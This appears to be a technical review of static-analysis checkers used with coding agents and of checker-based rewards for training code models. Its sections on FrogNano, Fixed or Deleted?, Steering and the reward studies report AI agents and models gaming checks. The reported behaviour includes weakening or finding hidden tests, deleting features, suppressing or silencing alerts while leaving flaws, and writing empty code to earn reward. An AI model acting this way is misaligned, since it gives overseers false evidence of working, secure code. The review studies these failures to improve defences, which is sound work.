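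At Facebook, whether developers acted on an alert depended heavily on when they received it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of deploying the analyzer Infer, with the same analysis and false positive rate in both. Developers fixed almost none of the issues when they received them as a list from a scan of the whole codebase, but over 70% when Infer commented on a change while its author was still working on it.

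*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an "effective false positive" as an alert that leads to no positive action by the developer. This includes correct warnings that developers ignore because they don't understand them, but not incorrect warnings that prompt them to clean up the code. Google expects checks that comment during code review to keep effective false positives below 10%.

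These measures depend on a developer who decides whether an alert is worth acting on. A coding agent may change the code after every alert, right or wrong, so a high fix rate would say little about the checker. (The next section covers how agents react to false alarms.)

Suppressions are no better as a measure of accuracy. According to Sajadi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues found that developers commonly suppress warnings in the code. They do so because of false positives, but also because of unclear messages, badly configured analyzers, third-party code and their own decisions to accept a problem. A suppression also covers only one place in the code, so the same mistaken pattern triggers a new alert elsewhere.

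#### The 30% limit

Pellew and Raza write that developers stop trusting a tool when its false positive rate exceeds roughly 30%, without citing a source. The number may come from *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, an account of how Coverity turned a research project into a commercial bug finder. Pandita (2016) quotes the account in a review: "In our experience, more than 30% easily cause problems." This is a vendor's rule of thumb, and part of the reasoning behind it is commercial. Pandita explains that an expensive tool needs someone at the customer to champion it, and false alarms give that person's rivals grounds for criticism.

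Tolerance for false alarms also varies. O'Callahan (2017) recalls that minimizing false positives used to take up a large part of every static analysis project, but says some developers now work through piles of them in case one is real.

Coverity's 30% limit seems to apply to the share of alerts that are false, not the share of compliant code that gets an alert. The checker in the worked example has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning it flags 5% of compliant changes, but 83% of its alerts are false, well above 30%. The table shows the highest false positive rate that would meet each limit, with 20 violations in 1,000 changes and a recall of 50%.

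| Largest acceptable share of false alerts | Basis | False positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Coverity's experience | 0.44% |
| 15–20% | What developers said they expect, in a 2016 study that Sajadi and colleagues cite | 0.18–0.26% |
| 10% | Google's target for alerts without positive action | 0.11% |

The checker could flag at most about one compliant change in 900 and still meet the last limit. None of these limits comes from measuring when developers give up on a checker. Facebook's fix rates do measure developers' behavior, but only for one tool at one company.

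Pellew and Raza argue that the 30% limit concerns usability, not security. In their example, a tool with a 30% false positive rate and 90% recall protects more code than one with a 5% false positive rate and 25% recall. With 20 violations in 1,000 changes, the first tool would raise 18 true and 294 false alerts, and the second 5 true and 49 false. The first protects more code as long as reviewers recognize at least 6 of the 18 real violations among its 312 alerts. If they skim the alerts or switch the tool off, its higher recall doesn't help, so usability also affects security.

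### Broad rules applied to an agent's actions

The same arithmetic applies to rules that check an agent's actions as well as the code it submits. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a small coding agent from Microsoft Research and check whether it cheated on a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. The benchmark uses hidden tests to check whether each repair works. An agent could cheat by finding those tests or the official fix, or by weakening the tests it can see.

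The team's rules searched the agent's commands, their output, its edits and its claims of success for signs of cheating. They flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and a second stage upheld 31 of those, for a precision of 5.7%. If the rules missed no cheating, they flagged 515 of 2,468 honest runs, a false positive rate of 21%. When only about 1% of runs involve cheating, a rate that high makes most alerts false, even if the rules catch every case.

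Many false alarms came from normal debugging. A project's version history can include the fix for the bug, and an agent that reads it is copying the answer. But the command can look almost the same as one that reads an old commit to find out when the bug appeared, which is ordinary work. Rules also matched when an agent added a test for its own repair or downloaded data that the bug report linked to. In tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx, about 200 of 220 submitted changes included identical edits to build settings. The agent had not made these edits, which were already in the prepared test environment.

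The 31 confirmed cases aren't certain either. Language models decided them by majority vote, after being told that most flagged runs were innocent and that they should abstain when unsure. About five of the decisions were borderline, since the agent may simply have misunderstood the correct behavior. Kim and colleagues also give the share of runs with cheating attempts as 2.5% in one place and 3.07% in another, but 31 out of 2,499 is 1.2%. With the higher figures, precision would be 11% to 14%.

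The team had made the rules broad on purpose and never treated a match as proof. The rules were helpful as a first filter because they left only about a fifth of the runs for the more resource-intensive second stage to examine. If the team had rejected every run with a match, it would have rejected hundreds of honest ones.

### Using a language model to sort alerts

A common way to reduce false alarms is to have a language model read each alert with the code and discard the false ones. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested this on the synthetic OWASP Benchmark. Semgrep scanned the code, and a model then decided whether each finding was real, given its weakness type and the source file. The counts of true alerts below are calculated from the published F1 scores.

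| | Semgrep alone | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1,273 | 1,233 |
| False alerts | 560 | 64 |
| Recall | 90% | 87% |
| Precision | 69% | 95% |

The model discarded 496 false alerts and 40 true ones. If it did equally well on the 59 alerts in the worked example, about 10 true and 6 false alerts would remain, and precision would rise from 17% to 63%.

The model probably wouldn't do as well on real projects. Semgrep's recall is 90% on this suite but less than 20% on RealVuln, which shows how much easier the synthetic cases are. Each case is short, so the model usually has all the context it needs. The suite has also been public for years, and the model may have learned it in training. In the tests by Xu and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.5 judged whole programs and flagged 305 of 400 secure ones, a rate that would leave most false alarms in place.

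The more serious risk is that the model discards real violations. A false alarm that the model keeps takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, but if the model discards a true alert, the change looks like one that passed the scan. QASecClaw partly reduces this risk by keeping all the alerts in a batch if the model times out or returns an unusable answer, but this doesn't help when the answer is well-formed but wrong.

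Ameen's team illustrate the task with a query that is safe because the program first calls a function named `sanitizeAsInteger`. If a function like this is defined in another file, the model may have only the name to judge by, and an agent can give any function a reassuring name.

The same risk applies to the second stage in FrogNano. The three model judges agreed on 93% of their verdicts, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right about the 515 runs they didn't uphold.

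Sajadi and colleagues also object that a model used to sort alerts has to run again after every scan, which can become expensive, and that its reasoning may be hard to reproduce. They prefer to have a model rewrite the query once, so that people can inspect the change and every later scan gives the same result. As described earlier, agents with a template rewrote the query successfully in more than half of the tasks. But on log injection, the query behind most of the false alarms, each of the two agents succeeded in only one task out of five.

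## What agents do when the checker's findings are fed back to them

An agent usually edits the code in response to a false alert that a developer might ignore, so the value of a check also depends on what the agent does with each alert.

### The loop and how it can end

A feedback loop runs as follows:

1. The agent writes or changes some code.
2. The checker scans the code and returns its alerts, each with a line number, a rule and a message.
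3. The agent edits the code in response.
4. The checker scans the new version. If it still reports something, the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The loop stops when the checker reports no findings. Fixing the problem achieves this, but so do several other edits. The examples below use the rule against building SQL from user input.

| Result | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
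| Real repair | The agent passes the input as a query parameter | An oracle confirms it |
| Broken program | The new query fails when it runs | A build or ordinary tests |
| Deleted feature | The agent removes the search function | A comparison with the original change |
| Suppressed alert | The agent adds `# nosec` to the line | A search for new suppressions |
| Alert gone, violation left | The rule no longer matches, but visitors can still inject SQL | A security test, an attack or an expert |

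If the agent runs out of rounds, the alerts remain and a gate blocks the change, so somebody finds out. The checker does not distinguish between the five results in the table.

### Repairs with and without findings

The clearest evidence that feedback can work comes from *Fixed or Deleted?*, the study with 31 planted defects in 25 pull requests. Wynter had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repair each pull request five times in each of two set-ups, with three models of different sizes. In one, the agent worked alone, with an instruction to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In the other, it received findings from CodeAssure, the checker made by Wynter's company. Each finding gave a location and a repair goal but no patch, and the agent could make a second attempt if findings remained.

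A run counted as repaired only if every planted defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there. Each model had 125 runs per set-up.

| | Haiku 4.5 (small) | Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | Fable 5.1 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, agent alone | 26% | 46% | 45% |
| Repaired, with findings | 69% | 90% | 93% |
| Repaired, with findings but no deletion check | 54% | 70% | 85% |
| Runs with feature deleted, agent alone | 13 | 31 | 44 |
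| Runs with feature deleted, with findings | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with feature deleted, with findings but no deletion check | 19 | 29 | 17 |

The findings helped most when agents couldn't infer the rule from the code. When the defect was visible in the code, such as a renamed function with outdated callers, agents without findings had repaired it in at least 14 of 15 runs before the compile check. They repaired architecture violations in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without findings and in 35 to 45 with them, so much of the difficulty seems to be discovering the rule. With findings, the medium model repaired violations in twice as many runs as the largest model did without them, at about a fifth of the cost.

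Wynter also gave the two smaller models comments from GitHub Copilot's code review, which ran in its default configuration without custom instructions about the projects' rules. The models' repair rates didn't change significantly. No group of agents received the full list of rules without the findings, so a good instruction file might provide some of CodeAssure's advantage.

CodeAssure was also close to an ideal checker for this test, because it had detected every defect and reported nothing that needed fixing on the five correct pull requests. A loop built on the free tools with their default rules would have had few findings to pass to the agent.

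### Deleting the feature

Working alone, the largest model deleted the feature in 44 of 125 runs. The planted defect was usually in a file that the pull request had added, and deleting that file was the shortest way to "fix any problems" the change introduced. The model would have scored 80% instead of 45% if the score had depended only on whether the defect was gone.

CodeAssure prevents most of these deletions by reporting deleted files back to the agent. When Wynter turned that check off, deletions rose from 7, 2 and 0 to 19, 29 and 17. The medium model then deleted the feature almost as often as it had without any findings, and the small model deleted it more often than it had without them. Telling the agents which rule they had broken and where evidently wasn't enough to make them keep the feature.

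The deletion check significantly raised the repair rates of the two smaller models. The largest model's rate rose from 85% to 93%, which could be due to chance. Nine of its rewrites in one project didn't compile, and the agents had no compiler to check them with.

The check also works only on whole files. In 21 Python repairs across all the set-ups, the agent kept the file but removed what the pull request had added. For example, it deleted a validator (code that checks incoming data) because the validator's import broke a layering rule. This cleared the finding but left the data unchecked.

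### When the checker reports only part of the problem

One pull request added a required parameter to a shared function but didn't update four existing calls. CodeAssure reported one of the four. Given that finding, the small model fixed only the reported call in four of five runs and left the other three broken. Without findings, it had fixed the defect in all five runs. The larger models gave the parameter a default value, which fixed every call. Wynter says that CodeAssure now reports all four.

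When code is already correct, a team wants the agent to stop if the checker reports nothing. Agents told to review the five correct pull requests changed the code in 66 of 75 runs, and in 5 of those they deleted the feature. CodeAssure had no findings, and agents told to fix its findings edited nothing. The difference in instructions may explain some of this. But an agent that stops when the alerts stop will also leave any problems the checker missed, so the checker's recall limits what the loop can repair.

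### Interrupting the model as it writes

Most feedback loops scan finished code, but Lunghi and colleagues designed two methods that scan it while the model is writing. In both, a control program runs Semgrep each time the model completes a line, if the code so far is valid Python. If Semgrep raises an alert, the program stops the model, removes the flagged code, shows the model the alert and lets it continue.

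The methods differ in where they put the alert:

- **Comment** has the model announce each block of code in a comment before writing it. After an alert, the control program goes back to the last announcement and adds a comment that begins "I will avoid this issue" and continues with Semgrep's message.
- **Steering** removes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert to the end of the user's request. It includes a recommended fix, which another model wrote in advance for each rule. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert returns, the model starts again from the beginning, because an early choice, such as importing a particular package, can lead to the same mistake.

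Lunghi's team compared these with two other methods. In FDSP, an older loop, the model reads Bandit's report on the whole program and tries several fixes. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its own code without a checker. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the benchmark whose tasks favor the analyzers.

| Method | Works and is secure | Works | Works and has no alerts | Output tokens, relative to no guidance |
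|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5% | 96.3% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Comment | 45.7% | 81.3% | 22.4% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 64.4% | 82.2% | 57.1% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 77.6% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine, no checker | 63.5% | 89.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |

Steering raised the share of working, secure programs by about 12 percentage points, even though it broke some programs. FDSP did slightly better but used nearly six times as many tokens. Self-Refine came close without any alerts, so much of the gain may not require the analyzer. Steering used few tokens but took 9.6 times as long as unguided generation because the control program kept stopping to scan.

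The gain didn't carry over to the other benchmarks. On SecEvalPlus, where the analyzers flag almost nothing, no method did significantly better than unguided generation. On BaxBench, Steering made the results significantly worse. Neither of the two older Qwen models improved significantly on any benchmark.

For each rule that interrupted Steering, Lunghi and colleagues also recorded what happened to the program. The table combines all three benchmarks.

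| Outcome | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved: alert gone, program works and is secure | 1 | 15 | 64 |
| Broke: program stopped working | 24 | 51 | 32 |
| Silenced: alert gone, program works but is insecure | 9 | 20 | 28 |
| Did nothing: alert remained, or program was secure without guidance | 60 | 204 | 220 |
| Already broken without guidance | 12 | 30 | 10 |
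| Total | 106 | 320 | 354 |

Even DeepSeek had 28 silenced cases for 64 solved ones, though some of those programs may only have kept a different weakness.

Results depended on how much code the fix affected. One rule requires a safer XML parser, which usually means replacing one library with another. DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 of these cases and broke 2. Another rule flags `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and removing it often means restructuring the program. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 cases and broke none, but Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. A team with a weaker model might therefore send it only the alerts with a simple, local fix.

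### Obeying false alarms

In 83 cases, Semgrep interrupted a Steering run to flag the setting that allows outside connections, which BaxBench requires. In all 83, the application worked when the model had no guidance. The models removed the setting in 79 of these cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first.

A server changed in this way typically accepts connections only from inside its own container, so both the functional tests and the attacks fail because they can't reach it. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that was both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that an attack could exploit also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but that doesn't by itself show better security.

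The outcome labels understate this kind of damage. Only 38 cases under this rule are labeled "broke", probably because a working program that was already secure is labeled "did nothing" even if the guidance broke it. False alarms on good code are therefore the hardest failures to see in the outcome table.

A model that acts on every alert will often change code that was already secure. On RiskyPy, 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs were secure.

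The models didn't always ignore alerts that contradicted the task, even when told to. Many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches an address supplied by the user, and Semgrep flags such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53.4% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that a team should filter out alerts that contradict the task before the model sees them. They also propose making the model either fix each finding or justify the flagged code against the specification, but they haven't tested this.

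### Letting the agent suppress alerts

An agent that is allowed to reject an alert needs a way to clear it, usually by suppressing it. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that classifies each SonarQube warning as true or false, then fixes the true ones and suppresses the false ones. It can search the project and read the rule's documentation before deciding.

Obeying a checker's finding can be the wrong choice. In one example, SonarQube reported an unused field in a Java class and recommended removing it. But the Lombok library was generating the class's constructor from its fields, so removing the field would have broken the code that called the constructor. SonarQube's makers later corrected the rule.

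The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, classified 304 of 1,000 warnings as false. Joos and colleagues checked 100 of those verdicts by hand and found 81 correct. In the other 19 cases, the agent would have suppressed a warning about code that needed fixing. Most of the warnings concerned code quality and only about 3% concerned security, so the error rate for a security gate could be quite different.

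Before accepting an edit, the system builds the project, scans it again and runs the tests. These checks work fairly well for repairs. Of the 178 repairs of correctly classified warnings that passed all three checks and were then reviewed by hand, 170 were correct. A suppression comment doesn't change what the program does, so the build and tests can't detect a mistaken one, and the new scan leaves out the suppressed alert. The system accepted 303 of the 304 suppressions.

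A suppression may also cover more than the original alert. SonarQube's `//NOSONAR` comment silences every warning on its line. Its class-level annotation can silence warnings about code added to the class later, so Joos and colleagues told the agent to prefer the comment.

Suppressions can also make up most of what a system reports as success. In *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026), agents added type information to two old JavaScript projects, guided by errors from the TypeScript compiler. They could suppress an error if fixing it would change how the program behaved. According to the abstract, the system "resolves all 633 initial type errors", but the agents added an average of 409 suppressions. Pohle counted 383 as necessary and 26 as avoidable, for example because the agent had silenced every use of a faulty value instead of dealing with its source. Some of the necessary suppressions were for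 real bugs, which the agents marked for human review.

These are compiler errors in one company's code, and both systems explicitly allow suppression. Neither study measures how often an agent suppresses a security alert without permission.

### Fewer alerts with little gain in security

The oracle confirmed only two of the twelve RiskyPy comparisons mentioned earlier. Those comparisons cover four methods (Comment, Steering, FDSP with Bandit and FDSP with Semgrep) on three models. For the two Qwen models, the share of working programs without alerts rose by 22 to 30 points, but the share of working, secure programs changed by between −4.6 and +0.5 points.

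The same gap is smaller in stronger models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested a loop that gives the model up to three findings per round from Bandit and two other Python tools, with security findings first. The loop keeps an edit only if the number of findings falls and the tests visible to the model pass. The study used SonarQube to count security alerts on one set of tasks, and BaxBench's tests and attacks to check whether applications worked and were secure on another.

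| Model | Programs with a security alert, one attempt | After the loop | Working, secure applications, one attempt | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7% | 13.8% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.9% | 16.1% | 26.4% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.8% | 15.4% | 33.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 48.7% | 16.5% | 30.2% | 36.3% |

The loop cut the number of flagged programs by about two-thirds. The share of working, secure applications rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, but only the gains for the two Gemma models exceeded the margin of error. SonarQube's count isn't independent of the loop, because it includes Bandit's reports.

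Even the gains on BaxBench may come mostly from the extra attempts. Kadam compared the loop with a method that used the same number of model calls to generate four programs and kept the one that ranked best on the visible tests and the checker's findings. This method did about as well as the loop on BaxBench for every model.

The loop also seemed to break some code despite the visible tests. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with hidden tests, three of the four models scored 5 to 10 points lower with the loop than with a single attempt. The drop didn't appear on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained. Kadam thinks the HumanEval+ result may have occurred because the models had already seen the tasks in training, or because their scores had little room to rise.

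### Protective code lost over repeated edits

Code can become less safe even when the scan after every edit is clean. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had models revise small Python and Java programs ten times in a row. Some requests were for new features, better performance or stronger security, and others were vaguer. The programs started with protective code, which the models sometimes removed without triggering an alert.

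In one example, when asked to simplify the code, the model deleted a function that validated user input. The database query still used parameters, so Semgrep reported nothing. The program was still protected against SQL injection, but it had lost a layer of protection. When asked for an administrator shortcut, the model introduced a more serious flaw, a route that skipped the permission check. In both cases the problem was a missing check, which is hard to express as a pattern.

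Chen and colleagues then compared several safeguards using GPT-5-Nano. The middle column counts sequences of edits that ended with more serious Semgrep alerts than they began with. The last column counts those that ended with more security problems according to Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that reviewed the code before and after the edits.

| Safeguard | More serious Semgrep alerts | More security problems found by the reviewer |
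|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Semgrep gate after each edit | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Test gate after each edit | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep and test gates | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The reviewer found that 20.8% of the sequences run with the Semgrep gate had become less secure, compared with 12.5% of those run without a gate. The paper concludes that the gate made the hidden losses worse. The evidence for that is weak. Each model ran 96 sequences, so the difference is at most 20 against 12, which could be chance. The reviewer can also make mistakes.

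The total number of lines changed was slightly lower with the Semgrep gate than without it, which doesn't support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the model took a clean scan as a sign of safety and attempted larger rewrites. The test gate used no scanner but had an even higher rate of hidden losses, and combining the two gates brought the rate back to 12.5%. The safer reading is that the Semgrep gate eliminated the increase in serious Semgrep alerts, but there was no sign that it prevented the other losses.

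The full system lists protective elements, such as validation functions and permission checks, and rejects an edit that removes an important one. Like CodeAssure's deletion check, it compares the new code with the old, whereas an ordinary rule checks only the new code. But the system completed 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% without a safeguard, so its low rate of hidden losses may be partly due to the edits it rejected.

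## What happens when a model is trained or selected to pass the checker

When an agent edits its code after an alert, the underlying model doesn't change, so it will make the same kinds of mistake on the next task. Training changes what the model writes in the first place. If a developer rewards a model for writing code that triggers no alerts, the checker may soon report nothing, whether or not the code still violates the policy.

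### How recall can fall to zero

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and the checker raises no false alarms. The checker detects a violation in 30 of them, another 10 contain a violation it can't detect, and 60 comply. The developer then trains the model until it triggers no alerts. After training, 15 of the 30 programs that were flagged comply, and the other 15 contain violations that the checker can't detect.

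| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable violations | 30 | 0 |
| Undetectable violations | 10 | 25 |
| Compliant programs | 60 | 75 |
| Recall | 30 / 40 = 75% | 0 / 25 = 0% |
| Violations among programs that pass | 10 of 70 (14%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

Nobody has changed the checker. Recall fell because the model now writes different violations.

Training reduced the model's policy violations from 40 programs in 100 to 25, but a pass is now weaker evidence that a program follows the policy. If the team had kept the untrained model, discarded flagged programs and asked for new ones until they passed, about 14% of the merged programs would have broken the policy. Training achieves a lower rate than that only if it turns more than six in seven of the detectable violations into clean code.

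Recall drops to zero regardless of how many of the 30 programs become clean and how many become undetectable violations. If all of them became clean, 10 violations would remain, and if all of them became undetectable, 40 would remain, but the team would see 100 passes in both cases.

Selection has a different effect from training, because keeping the best of several attempts doesn't change what the model writes. If every attempt had the odds in the first column, keeping an alert-free one would give the same 14%. But tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that on a hard task 85% of attempts contain a detectable violation, 10% contain an undetectable one and 5% comply. With one attempt and a gate, the team merges an undetectable violation 10% of the time. With ten attempts, it gets at least one alert-free version about 80% of the time, and two-thirds of those versions break the policy, so it merges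 an undetectable violation about 54% of the time.

### Goodhart's law, and when the pressure helps

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary economics, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). In the example above, the regularity is that code without alerts usually complies, which was true of 86% of passing programs before training and 75% afterwards. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025), Keith Hoskin formulated the familiar version about measures and targets, and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

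Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much damage to expect. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. A security checker allows at least one very large gap, because an empty file gets a perfect score but is useless.

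The same pressure can also produce code that follows the policy. A checker gives a real repair and a hidden violation the same score, so the score alone can't teach a model to prefer the repair. What the model learns depends on which alert-free programs it already tends to write and on what else the developer rewards. It is likely to learn the ordinary repair when that is also the easiest way to avoid the alert, as query parameters often are for SQL. A rule that leaves few alert-free ways to break the policy also helps. Requiring every query to be a fixed string leaves fewer than banning joined strings does.

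### How an analyzer enters the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs, a scoring function scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five kinds of score: whether the answer contains code, whether the code parses, what a static checker reports, how closely the code resembles a reference solution, and how many tests it passes.

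Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined a static detector with tests in a method called REAL. The detector uses taint tracking, and the team designed it to flag too much rather than too little. The reward for a program that runs is:

Reward = α × (1 if the detector finds nothing, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × share of unit tests passed

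The weight α is between 0 and 1, and a program that doesn't run scores −1. Yao's team also trained models with only one of the two terms. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 164 general security tasks and 85 database tasks. A program "works" if it passes all its unit tests.

| Reward | Security tasks: works | No findings | Both | Database tasks: works | No findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
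| None (untrained) | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 78.1% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 34.2% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and detector | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Leaving the checker out of the reward is also risky. When the model was rewarded only for passing tests, the share of its database programs with no checker findings fell from 88% to 6%. The tests didn't penalize unsafe queries, and the model evidently learned to write them.

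Using the detector alone did little to increase the share of working code, and in some experiments reduced it. On another dataset, Yao's team found that a model rewarded only for clean scans learned to write empty programs or comments. A much smaller model was trained only to satisfy a type checker on programming puzzles. After training, 99.8% of its solutions had no findings, but the share that worked had fallen from 19.7% to 4.4%. Kadam cites a 2026 study in which static-analysis penalties alone led small models to write shorter programs.

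Adding tests to the reward stops a model from earning it with an empty file, but it doesn't show that the remaining programs are secure. The "no findings" columns come from the same detector that supplied the reward, a weakness that Kadam also points out. In the example with 100 programs, that column would show 100% even though 25 violations remained. Yao's team also found that training with their detector gave better results than training with security tests, but they measured those results with the same detector.

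At least some of the improvement was real. In one database task shown in the paper, the model first inserted user input directly into the query, but later in training it used query parameters instead.

### Stopping a model from writing nothing

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, ran into the empty-program problem with a commercial analyzer, Amazon's CodeGuru. Their reward was 1 if a response passed every check and 0 otherwise, and the models learned that writing no code always counts as secure. The team couldn't simply give such responses nothing, because a model should refuse to write malware, and refusing is better than writing vulnerable code. They settled on three levels for secure-coding tasks:

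| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Code that passes the checks | 1 |
| Refusal without code | 0.8 |
| Code that fails a check | 0 |

Under this scheme, writing code has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the code passes more than 80% of the time. On tasks designed to provoke vulnerabilities, a weaker model's code may well pass less often than that. Liu and colleagues also trained on ordinary programming tasks and harmless security questions, where refusing earns nothing, and they report that the model refused harmless requests less often after training. The 0.8 reward for refusing therefore doesn't seem to have caused much unnecessary refusal, but it might in a project without those other tasks.

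The analyzer also shaped the training tasks. Liu's team collected 91,974 pieces of code that might be vulnerable, kept the 7,288 in which static analysis confirmed a flaw, and had a model write prompts that would lead to similar code. The training therefore concentrates on weaknesses that an analyzer can detect. The model gets little practice at avoiding other weaknesses and no penalty for producing them.

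Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a language model to judge security instead of using a static analyzer as the reward. They argue that analyzers cover too few weaknesses, run too slowly for thousands of programs per training step, and often need code that compiles. Because the judge would also call an empty program secure, they compared each new program with the one the code-writing model wrote for the same task before training.

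A secure verdict earns 2 points. The new program earns 1 point for length if it is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one. It loses half a point if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and 2 points if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. Similarity between the two programs' syntax trees is scored from 0 to 1. Correct formatting earns 1 point.

Total = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

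| Program | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, same length, similarity 0.8 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, same length | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 2 |
| Empty, similarity 0 | 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 | −3 |

These terms therefore make an empty program score lower than an insecure one without requiring any tests. But they can't distinguish a repair from a hidden violation of similar length and structure, so they don't narrow that gap.

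Wu's team also trained models with one term missing. Without the similarity term, the functionality score fell by 5.6 points and the safety score rose by 2.0, which fits that term's purpose. Without the length term, the safety score fell by 5.7 points and functionality rose slightly. The team suggests that the length limit keeps the model searching for small repairs near its original program, but they haven't tested this explanation.

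Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, gave 60% of the reward for working code and 40% for a clean Bandit scan. They tested four versions of a small model on 20 programming puzzles each. Bandit reported nothing on any of the programs, so the security score was the same for all four versions. Depending on the version, between 40% and 85% of the programs weren't valid Python, and Bandit can't analyze a file that doesn't parse. The average reward was 0.40 or 0.41, almost exactly what a program gets for a clean scan alone. This pilot is too small to show how well Bandit works as a reward, but it does show that code that can't run can get a perfect security score.

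Models exploit loose scoring in other ways too. In *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026), a model had to analyze a PowerShell script's flaws and write a repaired version. It skipped the analysis when the penalty for a bad one was too small. An early version of the reward measured only recall, and it kept rising while precision fell. The paper recommends reading samples of the model's output throughout training, because the score alone won't reveal these problems.

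### Six rewards graded on the same hidden tests

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of a static-analyzer reward with the alternatives. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and changed only the security half of the reward. The other half was always the share of unit tests passed. They used the same 655 training and 164 held-out tasks as Yao's team and repeated each run with three random seeds.

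Three security rewards, alone and in pairs, gave six configurations:

- **Static analyzer.** This is the detector from REAL.
- **Learned scorer.** SecCodePRM, which Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, introduced, is a language model that rates code step by step. Its training labels came partly from static analyzers, so it may share some of their blind spots.
- **Attacks.** In Le's own system, FALCON, a language model writes scripts that call the program with hostile inputs. The system runs them in a sandbox, and fixed detectors look for evidence that an attack worked. It discards scripts that fake a success. For training, Le's team prepared the scripts once and reused them.

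FALCON's reward also has gaps. A program loses points only if an attack demonstrably succeeds, so a program that no script successfully tests gets full marks. Le and colleagues chose this rule to avoid penalizing correct code.

The table gives the share of held-out tasks on which the program both worked and was secure, as measured by the benchmark's own unit and security tests.

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
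|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned scorer | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyzer and learned scorer | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Attacks and static analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and learned scorer | 52.0% | 77.3% |

(The paper gives the scores in the last two rows without labels. The table assumes that they follow the order in which it lists the rewards.)

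The static analyzer scored 10.5 points below the attacks on the smaller model and 11.6 below on the larger. It beat the learned scorer by 9.3 and 2.6 points, respectively. Combining the analyzer with the scorer did not help, perhaps because they miss many of the same flaws. Adding the analyzer to the attacks did help on both models, so its alerts provided some useful information that the attacks did not.

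The training reward rose steadily in all six configurations. But when either the static analyzer or the learned scorer supplied the reward for the 3B model, its held-out score eventually fell while the reward kept rising. Someone watching only the reward would not have noticed that the model was getting worse.

The static reward probably still left both models better than before training. In Yao's tests, the untrained 3B and 7B models passed all unit tests on only 28% and 30% of the same tasks, so the share that was both working and secure can't have been higher. But much of the gain may come from the unit tests in the reward. None of Le's six configurations used unit tests alone, so we can't tell from them how much the analyzer contributed.

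Yao's team reported that 60.4% of the 3B model's programs worked and had no findings from the team's own detector. In Le's rerun, which used hidden security tests instead, the figure was 38.8%. The two teams also used different training algorithms, so the different security checks may explain only part of the gap. For the 7B model, the figures were closer, at 61.6% and 57.1%.

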